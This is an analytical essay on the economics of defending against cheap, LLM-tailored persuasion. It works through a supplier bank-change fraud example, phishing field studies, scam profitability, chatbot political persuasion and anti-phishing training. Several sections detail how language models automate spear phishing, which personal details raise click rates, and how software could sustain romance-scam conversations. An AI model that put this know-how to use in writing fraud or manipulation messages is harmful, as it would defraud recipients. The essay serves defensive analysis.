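# The Economics of Defence When Tailored Persuasion Costs Less Than Checking It

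## Why checking a message can cost more than writing it

Tailored persuasion means writing to one person or office using details chosen to fit that reader, such as their name, their current project or the supplier they paid last month. Salespeople, campaigners, job applicants and fraudsters have long done this, but until recently the work of researching each reader limited how many messages they could write. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can now do the research and writing for a few cents, while checking the result still takes up somebody's working time. The economics of defence concerns how recipients should use that time and which protections reduce the need for checking.

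Suppose a clerk who pays invoices for a building firm gets an email that appears to come from the accounts manager of a scaffolding supplier. The writer names the site where the scaffolding is standing and mentions the colleague who signed for the last delivery. The writer then says the supplier has changed banks and asks the clerk to use the new account for the invoice due on Friday. The spelling is perfect and the tone is friendly. The sender could have found every fact in the email on the two companies' websites and a few social media pages.

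Such an email costs very little to write. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) built a system that searched the web for each target, summarised the results and drafted a message. Each email cost under three cents and took about 45 seconds of computing, compared with seven minutes for a researcher working by hand. Phishing is fraud by message, usually aimed at getting the reader to click a link or give up a password. The study's targets were university staff, so the scaffolding email illustrates the method but does not come from the study. Generating the text alone costs even less, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts it at $0.002 to $0.004 per email.

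The clerk cannot tell whether the email is genuine by rereading it, because an honest accounts manager would have written much the same. The clerk has to find the supplier's telephone number in the firm's own records, since the sender chose the one in the signature, then call, ask for someone who would know, perhaps wait for a call back, compare the account details, and write down the answer. This takes several minutes if all goes well, and at an assumed wage of $30 an hour, three cents covers 3.6 seconds of it.

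The sender needs text that agrees with what the clerk already knows, and software can assemble that from public material. To check the message, the clerk has to find out who controls the bank account, which the email cannot establish however carefully the clerk reads it. The clerk must do the same work even when the supplier really has changed banks. The check might take seconds if the two firms had agreed in advance on a secure way to announce new bank details.

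### What information uses up

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the general problem in a 1971 talk, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints long passages of it. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, which soon multiplied, and he observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. He argued that information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The rest of that sentence gets less notice but is more useful to a defender. In it, Simon adds that scarce attention has to be allocated among the sources competing for it, which makes this an economic problem with better and worse answers.

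Simon also observed that "most of the cost of information is the cost incurred by the recipient." He asked friends who doubted this to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel, and Simon allowed that the benefits might still outweigh the costs. Even with no dishonesty involved, the time readers spend on a good, fairly priced newspaper is worth more than the money they pay for it.

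This section measures cost in hours, which are convenient because an employer already knows what they cost. Simon used the same unit in a passage quoted in *Information and Attention*, where he wanted an information system to produce something that "demands fewer hours of attention than the input".

Checking a message takes longer than reading it, though. Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, broke attention into a series of operations, which Caulfield (2018) lists in order in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*. A person has to notice that something deserves attention, keep track of it, work out what it resembles, decide on a response, carry it out, and learn from the result whether the response was right. A clerk who has read the scaffolding email and thought "that's a bit odd" has finished the first operation. The telephone call, the comparison of account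 numbers and the note in the supplier's file come later and take most of the time.

### Who has paid for contact

Simon was talking about the cost of receiving a message. Somebody also has to pay for carrying it, and that bill has changed hands.

In Britain before 1840, the recipient normally paid for a letter as well as spending time reading it. The Postal Museum's *Rowland Hill’s postal reforms* describes charges that rose with distance and the number of sheets; a typical single letter from Dublin to London cost one shilling and threepence. But the addressee could look at the cover first and refuse the letter. According to The Victorian Web, some correspondents used this to communicate for free. The writer put a coded mark on the outside, and the addressee read it and declined delivery, so the Post Office carried the letter without being paid.

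Rowland Hill, a teacher, proposed in an 1837 pamphlet that the sender should pay postage in advance, at a low rate that did not vary with distance. Uniform penny postage followed in January 1840. USPS's *Winging it* records that in the United States the sender or the recipient could pay, or the two could split the charge, until prepayment became mandatory in 1855.

Prepayment made the sender pay for every extra letter, but a penny was so far below the old rates that letters did not become scarce. London Museum's *The Penny Post sparked a letter-writing revolution* gives 76 million letters for 1839 and 169 million for 1840, and the Postal Museum puts the total at almost 350 million by 1850. Britain changed the price and the payer at about the same time, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of charging the sender. They do show that correspondence can grow a great deal when senders pay,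 if the charge is small. The penny covered only delivery, so the sender still paid nothing for the reader's time.

A telephone caller usually pays for the call and interrupts the other person at a time the caller chose. When a person had to make each call, taking up ten minutes of someone's attention also took ten minutes of the caller's time, which limited how many people one salesman could bother in a day. Automatic diallers and recorded messages removed that limit.

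Email also removed the cost of postage. *Attention Economy*, a 2008 page by F. Heylighen on Principia Cybernetica Web, estimates how much time spam wastes. If an advertiser sends one message to 100 million people and each spends one second deciding to delete it, together they lose about 700 working weeks. The sender pays hardly anything and can make a large profit even if very few people respond. Heylighen also concluded that senders in this position gain no real advantage from choosing their audience.

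The calculation depends on readers taking only a second to delete each message. Bulk spam was cheap to send, but readers could dismiss it quickly because a message written for 100 million people seldom looks like one from their scaffolding supplier. Software can tailor messages while keeping the sender's cost low, and tailored messages are harder to dismiss at a glance. A thousand tailored emails at three cents each cost the sender $30. If each takes five minutes to check, the readers lose a total of about 83 hours.

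### The quantities that matter

The *sender* is whoever is trying to persuade, honestly or not. The *recipient* is the person or institution whose belief, money or decision the sender wants. A *tailored message* is one that the sender or the sender's software wrote for a single recipient, using information about that recipient. A *first-contact message* comes from a sender with whom the recipient has no history. The scaffolding email is a first-contact message even though the clerk knows the supplier, because the clerk has never dealt with the person who wrote it.

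| Letter | Quantity | Meaning | In the scaffolding case |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Sending cost | What one message costs its sender, including research on the recipient | A few cents of searching and computing |
| s | Scrutiny cost | What it costs the recipient to find out whether one message is what it claims to be | The clerk's time on the records, the call and the comparison |
| q | Harmful share | The fraction of incoming messages that would hurt the recipient if trusted | The fraction of bank-change requests that come from thieves |
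| L | Loss | What the recipient loses on average by trusting a harmful message | Friday's payment, plus the trouble of chasing it |
| B | Value of a genuine message | What the recipient gains by acting on an honest message | The right account on file, and a supplier who gets paid on time |
| G | Sender's gain | What the sender earns when a harmful message succeeds | Whatever the thief manages to keep |

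The difference between s and c for the same message is the *cost gap*.

The firm's loss, L, and the thief's gain, G, can be far apart, even though the thief takes the firm's money. The firm may also spend days with its bank and still owe the supplier for the scaffolding, and the thief may have to share the money with whoever provided the bank account. A vandal can do great damage and earn nothing. The difference matters because a profit-seeking sender compares c with G, while a sensible recipient compares s with the loss that a check might prevent.

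The harmful share, q, depends on which messages are counted. It may be tiny among all the emails that reach the building firm, but it is presumably much higher among requests to change a supplier's bank account. An estimate of q is therefore useful only with a value of s for the same messages.

People who think mainly about fraud tend to leave out B. A clerk who refuses every change of bank details will never pay a thief this way, but will also send payments to closed accounts. Treating a genuine message as harmful is a *false alarm*, and it loses some or all of B.

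### Deception and congestion

Cheap tailored messages can hurt a recipient in two separate ways.

Deception occurs when the recipient trusts a harmful message, as when the clerk updates the account and the firm pays a thief on Friday. More information does not necessarily protect against this. In a passage that Caulfield reproduces, Martin Shubik, another member of Simon's panel, remarked that one can easily swindle the unwary by giving them financial details and footnotes they do not understand. The clerk understands everything in the scaffolding email, but its details mislead in a similar way. The site name and the colleague's name are accurate but have no bearing on who owns the bank account. Simon protected himself with a rule from his father, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman". A fast talker can produce arguments more quickly than a listener can refute them, and the listener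 finds the flaw the next day.

Congestion occurs when honest and dishonest messages together demand more time than the recipient has, and it can occur even when every message is honest. Simon's example was a foreign ministry whose teletypes, the machines that printed incoming dispatches, fell behind whenever world events picked up. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the minister, could absorb the larger volume. The backlog moved from the machines to these officials, even though every dispatch was genuine, as far as Simon's account shows.

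The two harms, fraud and delay, can make each other worse. A payments desk might have time for twenty careful checks a day but receive forty requests that need one. Either twenty suppliers wait, or staff give each request half the attention it needs and are more likely to miss a fraud. If the firm then loses money, it might order staff to check everything carefully. That may well reduce fraud, but it also lengthens the queue, and most of the delayed suppliers are honest. A defence can therefore stop many frauds and still do more harm than good, which a count of frauds alone would not show.

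Fraud provides the clearest examples because the missing money is easy to see, but tailored persuasion has many other uses. Heylighen's list of people with something to gain from attention already included lobbyists, pressure groups and political parties as well as advertisers. For example, a candidate writes to a voter about the bus route outside the voter's house, a trade association writes to the one official drafting a rule, and a job applicant tailors a covering letter to the vacancy, as employers advise.

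Many of these messages are honest, and some are welcome. Software also helps people who have a real case but write poorly, so machine authorship is a poor indicator of harm. The harmful share therefore counts messages that would hurt the recipient, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Outside fraud, it is also harder to put a price on the loss, such as the loss from hiring the second-best candidate or drafting a regulation based on a false picture of public opinion. The many honest messages may also do more damage than the few dishonest ones.

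The natural first step in defending a desk or an inbox is to estimate the sender's costs, because c and G indicate which messages would be worth sending, and how many. The next is to estimate the recipient's scrutiny cost for each kind of message and the hours available for checking. With those figures and rough values for q, L and B, the recipient can decide which messages to check and which to accept or discard unchecked. The last step is to choose defences. A charge on senders raises c, and a good filter lowers q among the messages that reach a person, so a buyer who has estimated neither c nor q cannot tell whether the money was well spent.

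## Estimating what a tailored message costs and earns its sender

Someone who sends messages for profit needs the successes to pay for the failures. If a fraction p of messages succeed and each success earns G, then

profit per message = pG − c

and the sender breaks even when p equals c/G. Suppose Friday's scaffolding invoice is for $12,000, and the thief keeps half of it after paying whoever provides the bank account. With G at $6,000 and c at three cents, the thief breaks even if one email in 200,000 works. If clerks caught 999 of every 1,000 such emails, the thief would still make almost $6 on each one sent.

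This makes fraud look easier than it is, because three cents pays only for research and writing. The thief also needs an address to send from, someone to answer when the clerk writes back, and a bank account that will hold the money long enough to move it on. The success rate is even harder to estimate, because researchers can count how many people click a link in a test email but can't carry out the theft to see how many would lose money.

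### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues counted clicks among 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular anti-phishing training. The university told staff that the training was coming but not when. Its spam filter let every test email through, so the results don't account for emails a filter might have stopped.

A web search found public information about 4,010 of the employees. Of these, 3,310 received an email that software tailored to them, and 100 received one that a researcher wrote by hand. The other 600 received a generic email, as did all 3,731 people the search found nothing about.

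| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by software | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by software | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The published click rate for the software-tailored emails is 10.0% of emails sent. The other published rates are percentages of emails delivered, and on that basis the tailored rate is 10.4%. The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%, so tailoring seems to have multiplied the click rate by about 2.6.

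Part of that difference probably comes from who received which email. Most people in the generic groups had no public information attached to their addresses, and they may use email differently from colleagues who had some. The 600 people with public information who received a generic email make a fairer comparison. About 6% of them clicked, which reduces the estimated effect of tailoring to a factor of about 1.8. That estimate is rough because it depends on a few dozen clicks.

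The three-cent cost per email comes from $20 of searches and roughly $100 of computing for 4,010 emails. At a 10% click rate, each click costs 30 cents. A generic email costs almost nothing per reader, so a sender deciding whether to tailor should count only the extra clicks that tailoring brings. Each extra click costs about 50 cents measured against the 3.9% baseline, or about 70 cents against the fairer baseline.

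The paper's introduction also mentions a budget of $150 for emailing the 3,310 people in the main group, or 4.5 cents each. Czybik and colleagues itemise the $120 but do not show how they reached the $150, so three cents is the better estimate. The higher figure would raise the cost of a click to 45 cents.

The researcher's emails drew clicks much more often than the software's, although one expert wrote all of them and the group was small. At the clerk's $30 an hour, the researcher's seven minutes per email cost $3.50, or about $14 per click. Each extra click gained by using the researcher instead of software costs about $25. A thief with one very valuable target would gladly pay that, but writing to a list of 4,010 people would take about 470 hours of the researcher's time.

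People with the most public information clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for people with little and 12.1% for people with a moderate amount. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the software paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details that make an email convincing. But the measured loss of detail was slight, and people with a large public presence may instead be warier of strangers.

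Accuracy also matters. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail. The lowest level named the employer, and the highest added a coworker and a shared project. Each step up made the emails 2.40 points out of 100 more convincing to participants and raised the odds that they would say they'd click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to the channel made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers are weaker evidence about behaviour than the clicks at the university. Still, the scaffolding email would probably have done better with no site name than with the wrong one.

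The university's 498 clicks cost it no money because they led to a page explaining the exercise. A thief would still have had to get a password or a payment from each person. The scaffolding email doesn't contain a link. Its sender gets money only if the clerk changes the supplier's record and approves a payment, which people presumably do less readily than they open a web page.

### From clicks to money

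An earlier experiment found much higher click rates and also estimated profits. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers recruited around universities. Generic emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts and fully automated emails each from 54%, and automated emails with human corrections from 56%. This was notable because studies from the year before had found that software needed human help to match experts.

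However, the groups had only about 25 people each. The volunteers had signed up for a study, stated their fields of work, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The university's 10% is a better starting point than 54% for estimating p today.

The profit analysis is still useful because it sets out the steps between a click and a payment. Heiding and colleagues multiplied the click rate by the share of clicks that lead to money and by $136, an industry estimate of what one successful phish earns. They found no credible figure for that share, so they borrowed one from online marketing, where the median is 2.35% and industries range from 0.6% to 7.9%. They put the cost at five cents for software and sending, plus a minute of the sender's time, which is about nine cents at the average Russian wage.

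With the median share, each automated email makes the sender about $1.58. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building the system would cost $16,120 in engineering time, so the sender breaks even after 10,213 targets. The break-even point is 2,859 targets with the highest share and 54,123 with the lowest.

These results change a great deal if the click rate is 10%. With every other number unchanged, the average email makes about 18 cents, and the sender needs some 90,000 targets to recover the engineering cost. With the lowest share of paying clicks, the sender loses about six cents on every email and never recovers that cost. The loss comes from the minute of human time, without which the same email would make about three cents.

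Heiding and colleagues also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2016 simulation by Konradt and colleagues in which phishing paid so badly that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up. This is little comfort to a payments desk, because the $136 is an average over ordinary phishing and a supplier's invoice can be a hundred times larger.

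### Why targeted fraud used to need rich targets

Many people neglect basic precautions online and never lose anything. In 2010 Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Once a bulk sender has the equipment, ten million emails cost barely more than five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk. A targeted attacker has to work on each victim separately and so reaches far fewer people. To compensate, the attacker needs victims who are worth much more than average and whose wealth is visible to outsiders. Few people qualify, so a sensible attacker leaves everyone else alone.

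Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Software changes that calculation. This estimate uses the click rates and costs from the university experiment and, for lack of a better figure, a 2.35% conversion rate from marketing. An email that an expert spent seven minutes on is profitable only if a successful fraud earns more than about $615, compared with $13 for an email tailored by software. Counting only the cost of writing, it is now worth sending a tailored email to nearly everyone with a bank account.

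*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) lists spear phishing, meaning phishing aimed at a particular person, among the attacks that do not scale, because the cost rises with every extra target. Sending twice as many tailored emails still costs roughly twice as much, but at three cents each the extra cost deters hardly anyone.

A low cost per attempt also makes bad luck easier to survive. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who succeeds, on average, once in a thousand tries. After a thousand tries, there is a 37% chance that the attacker has found no victims. If each try cost $20, this attacker has lost $20,000 and cannot tell whether the plan is bad or merely unlucky. At three cents a try, the loss is $30, and the attacker can change the approach and start again.

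Getting the stolen money out has not become cheap in the same way. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive a transfer and quickly send it on by a method that nobody can reverse. Herley estimated that a mule could be used only once or twice, and that recruiting mules was the bottleneck in stealing bank passwords. If a gang's mules can handle only 50 payments a month, it steals more by choosing the 50 largest payments it can get, not by sending another million emails. Even if writing messages is almost free, these thieves may therefore still prefer to target firms that pay large invoices over people with a few hundred dollars in the bank.

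### Why crude scams choose gullible repliers

In the Nigerian scam, a stranger emails the recipient an offer to share a fortune and later asks for money to release it. The 2012 paper examines why scammers keep telling a story that most people recognise. On one website that catalogues these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

Herley began with an attacker who targets everybody. This is profitable only if the share of good targets, meaning people who would yield a profit, exceeds C/(G + C). C is the cost of an attack and G is the profit from a good target after subtracting that cost, so this is the same break-even rate as before. If one person in a hundred is a good target, each success has to bring in a net profit of 99 times the cost of an attempt for the attacker to break even.

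In this scam, the first email costs almost nothing to send, but the scammer then has to spend hours writing to each person who replies, and sometimes telephoning them. That time is wasted on anyone who sees through the story before paying. An absurd first email keeps most such people from replying, so the few people who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

The following numbers are made up to illustrate the argument. A million people receive either a far-fetched email or a plausible one, and each victim pays $2,000.

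| First email | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit if staff handle replies at $20 each | Profit if software handles them at 20 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 100 | 5 | $8,000 | $9,980 |
| Plausible | 10,000 | 20 | −$160,000 | $38,000 |

The plausible email attracts four times as many victims, but a scammer with human staff would lose money picking them out from the other repliers. When software makes conversation cheap, the plausible email becomes the better choice, even if the software is less persuasive than people. If it persuaded only half as many repliers to pay as human staff would, the scammer would still make $18,000.

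Nobody has tested Herley's explanation properly. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeeded. Perhaps inexperienced scammers send most of the Nigerian ones because the format is cheap and familiar, while a few people with better stories make most of the money. His argument about costs would still apply to any fraud that needs a long conversation.

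The most serious example is romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional relationship over a long period and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes operations that run on trafficked or coerced workers, who live in guarded compounds and each handle dozens of conversations at once. Software could do the same work without a compound that police could raid. How far it reduces scammers' need for gullible victims depends on whether it can keep a person's trust for as long as the workers do.

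Cheap automated conversation would also weaken a defence that Herley proposed, planting people who reply to scammers to waste their time. Volunteers already do this for fun. They can take up an hour of a scammer's day, but if a program held the conversation instead, the scammer would lose only a few cents.

### What it costs to change a vote

Political campaigns try to change opinions, and researchers can measure that change directly by asking people what they think before and after a message. The evidence on p is therefore better for political campaigns than for fraud.

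*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to shifted opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade and instructing it how to argue had more effect, increasing its persuasiveness by up to 51% and 27% respectively. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message did. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

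*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during election campaigns. Before the American election of 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points.

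Personal details seem to matter less here than in fraud, perhaps because the recipient is deciding something different. The clerk wants to know whether the writer really works for the scaffolding supplier, and the name of the site looks like evidence. A voter deciding about a tax wants reasons, not proof that the chatbot knows where they live, and most of the good reasons are the same for everybody.

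People were paid to take part in these experiments, whereas a campaign has to bear the cost of finding voters who are willing to talk to a chatbot about politics. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In their survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements among people exposed to them. They estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but thought the ordinary methods were much easier to scale.

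That saving is useful to a campaign but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing, because nearly all the money goes on getting the voter's attention. A campaign that already has that attention, for example from people who chose to use its chatbot, would pay much less. The estimate also assumes that the voter knows a campaign is involved or at least agrees to a conversation. The sender of a letter to one official who has to read it, or of a covering letter to an employer, pays nothing for the reader's attention.

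### Why good arguments are hard to find and easy to accept

A theoretical result suggests why software might be good at this work. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) imagines a sender who chooses which facts to reveal from a list of true ones. The recipient then updates their beliefs according to the rules of probability. The sender wants to know whether any selection would raise the recipient's belief in some claim above a chosen level.

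This is difficult because each fact can change what the others mean. A supplier changing banks seems innocent until you learn that its email account was broken into last week. The sender therefore can't just pick the most persuasive facts one at a time. With 30 facts there are more than a billion possible selections, though working out how far any one of them supports the claim takes a single calculation.

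Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case.

The published proof has a gap. It translates the problem into one about choosing sets that cover everything without overlapping, but it assumes that if no member is common to all the sets, no two of them overlap. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no member common to all three, yet every pair overlaps. The conclusion still holds because a different proof works. Suppose each fact rules out some of the ways the claim could be false, but also one of the ways it could be true. With suitable probabilities, the sender then needs the smallest collection of facts that together rule out every way the claim could be false. This is the set cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

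Wojtowicz also writes that the sender's work can grow exponentially with the number of facts, but NP-completeness alone doesn't support a claim that strong. The result also describes the hardest cases. If every fact on the list bears on the claim independently, the sender can just pick the favourable ones.

The result fits the history fairly well, since law firms and campaigns have always employed many clever people to look for arguments. Software that searches quickly makes such arguments cheaper to produce, even if it never finds the best one. The recipient can use Wojtowicz's quick check to judge how strongly the chosen facts support the claim, but not whether those facts are true or what the sender left out. To find a missing fact that would reverse the conclusion, the recipient has to search the evidence much as the sender did.

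### How fast the sender's costs are falling

The three-cent price is already out of date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates varied widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on a second.

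If computing costs for tailored emails fell 13-fold, the university experiment's computing bill would drop from $100 to about $8. The searches would still cost $20, so each email would cost about 0.7 cents, mostly for searches. The saving would be irrelevant to the thief with the scaffolding email, who would still need a bank account. The thief's break-even rate would fall from one in 200,000 to about one in 860,000.

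Lower prices matter more when a sender uses a lot of computing for each person, as in a conversation that lasts for weeks. They also make better models affordable. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely available models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced ones. A thief can run such a model at home, where no company can refuse the request or notice a pattern of abuse. Czybik and colleagues used small models like these and thought that stronger ones would do better. If a newer model matched the expert's 24% click rate, the sender would get more than twice as many clicks from the same list, which would be worth far more than saving two cents an email.

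## Estimating what your own scrutiny costs

To estimate what a check costs the building firm, someone should time the clerk's next few dozen checks, including time on hold, and take the mean. The mean is better than the median because the firm pays for every minute. If nine calls take three minutes each and the tenth takes 23, the median is three minutes, but the clerk has spent 50 minutes on ten checks, a mean of five.

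The clerk earns $30 an hour. If payroll taxes, insurance and holidays bring the firm's cost to $40 an hour, five minutes of the clerk's time cost $3.33, more than a hundred times the three cents the sender spent.

A check also interrupts whatever the clerk was doing. If getting back to it takes three minutes, that adds $2, although checks done in one batch each afternoon can share a single interruption. Then there are false alarms. Suppose that one check in 200 turns away a genuine request, perhaps because nobody at the supplier answered the telephone, and that the late payment and apologies cost $100. That adds 50 cents to the average check. In general,

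cost of a check = (checking time + time lost to interruption) × value of time + chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm

which comes to $5.83 here. The firm can measure the $3.33 with a clock and has to guess at the rest, so $3.33 is a sensible minimum for s.

### When everybody checks everything

A few dollars per check adds up to a very large cost if everyone has to check every message. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month, and a filter blocks half of them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) points out that even at a 99.9% success rate, roughly 15,000 harmful emails could still get through, or one in every thousand delivered.

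Each employee receives about 650 of the delivered emails. Spending five minutes checking each one would take 54 hours a month, about a third of a full-time job, and cost the hospital $50 million a month at $40 an hour. Even two extra seconds of suspicion per email would cost $333,000 a month, or about $22 for each harmful email, whether or not anyone spots it.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, estimated the cost of scrutiny for the 180 million American adults then online. He valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage, so an hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion. Security experts advised people to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing sites. If that took each person a minute a day, it would cost $15.9 billion a year. Herley put direct losses to phishing at $60 million a year, so perfect protection would have saved the average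 user 33 cents a year.

Victims also lose time. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and Herley assumed that each spent ten hours clearing up, an average of 2.22 minutes a year per user. Following the advice would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long, so he concluded that ignoring it was sensible. He calculated that advice that halved the risk would have to take less than 0.36 seconds a day, but that is the limit for advice that eliminates the risk, and halving it would justify only 0.18 seconds.

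There was even less reason to heed browser warnings about security certificates, which are supposed to show who runs a website. Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anybody from harm. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, so nearly every warning was a false alarm about an honest site.

People in the industry welcomed Herley's paper. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Rational Ignorance* (2009) said Herley had done everyone a favour, and Evron's *So Long, And No Thanks* (2010) presented the paper as an explanation of why user education fails. Platt's *Don't Get Me Started* (2011) blamed designers for giving instructions they should have known people wouldn't follow.

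The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed minute a day. Even one second a day adds up to six minutes a year, more than the 2.22 minutes that victims lose on average. A better objection is that thieves took the $60 million from a population in which many people were already careful. That figure limits what extra care could save, but losses might rise a great deal if everybody stopped being careful. Herley also noted that banks refunded most victims. An employer can't count on a refund, and one employee's mistake can expose the whole organisation.

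In *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), Herley said that strong passwords plainly help, but that nobody knew whether they help enough to justify the effort. He wanted experts to drop outdated advice and aim the rest at the people most at risk. The scaffolding clerk's phone call fits that recommendation fairly well, because it takes time only when somebody asks to change a bank account.

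### What reading a message can tell you

Checking a message is wasted effort if the recipient can't tell harmful messages from genuine ones. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) invented a company and created pairs of emails for it, one legitimate and one phishing, on the same subject. After brief training, 30 people sorted 146 emails. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones.

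At those error rates, if one email in a thousand in an ordinary inbox is harmful, people would flag about 150 genuine emails for each harmful one they catch. Following up those false alarms at $3.33 each would cost about $500 per harmful email caught. Hospital staff would probably flag fewer emails, since roughly half the emails in the experiment were phishing and the participants knew to look for it. But they would probably also miss more of the harmful ones.

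Better writing makes phishing harder to spot. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, finds that the persuasion techniques that distinguish human-written phishing from ordinary mail mostly fail to do so when a language model writes both. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, people found AI-written targeted phishing less suspicious than real phishing emails sent by criminals.

Field tests suggest that relevance matters more than visible mistakes. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, tested 26 warning signs on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Overall, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email, and preliminary survey results show no difference in clicking between types of warning sign. By contrast, Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found click rates of 7.0% for easy test emails and 15.0% for hard ones at a financial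 technology firm. The hard emails had few mistakes and also fitted the recipient's normal work. Tailoring achieves that fit cheaply.

Some recipients try to work out whether software wrote the message, but most can't tell, and the answer would be a poor test of harm anyway. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of people trying to spot AI-generated content. Seventeen of them, with 2,285 participants in total, gave no grounds for confidence that people do better than chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people gave almost identical ratings to news text from human writers and from six language models. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people were right 50% to 52% of the time, and other work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

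These mistakes also hurt honest writers. Raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* recognised only five of 30 human-written texts as purely human. People who use language models for writing every day do much better, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, so a firm might have one or two good judges. But recognising AI-written text wouldn't let them tell the clerk whose bank account it is.

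### What training adds

Organisations often respond by training people to read more carefully. The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned employees to a control group or one of four kinds of training, and sent each employee a test email every month. Those who clicked saw a lesson if they were in a training group and an error page if they were in the control group.

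Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, so a sender who kept trying would eventually have reached most of them.

More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later. Ho and colleagues think the lesson probably taught them something, because people who completed a static page showed no such benefit. But fewer people completed the interactive lessons, and those who did may already have been more careful.

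The hospital also required an annual security course, and staff who had taken it recently clicked as often as those who had taken it long before. If the course takes half an hour, it costs this group about $400,000 a year in staff time. Since everybody had to take it, the comparison can't show how staff would behave without any course.

Rozema and Davis tested 12,511 employees. The click rate was 10.5% among those with training and 9.8% among those without, a difference that chance could explain. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's. Training also seemed to help with the hardest emails, which most resemble tailored ones. Rozema and Davis dismiss this pattern as not statistically significant, but their p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The pattern is worth testing again with a larger control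 group.

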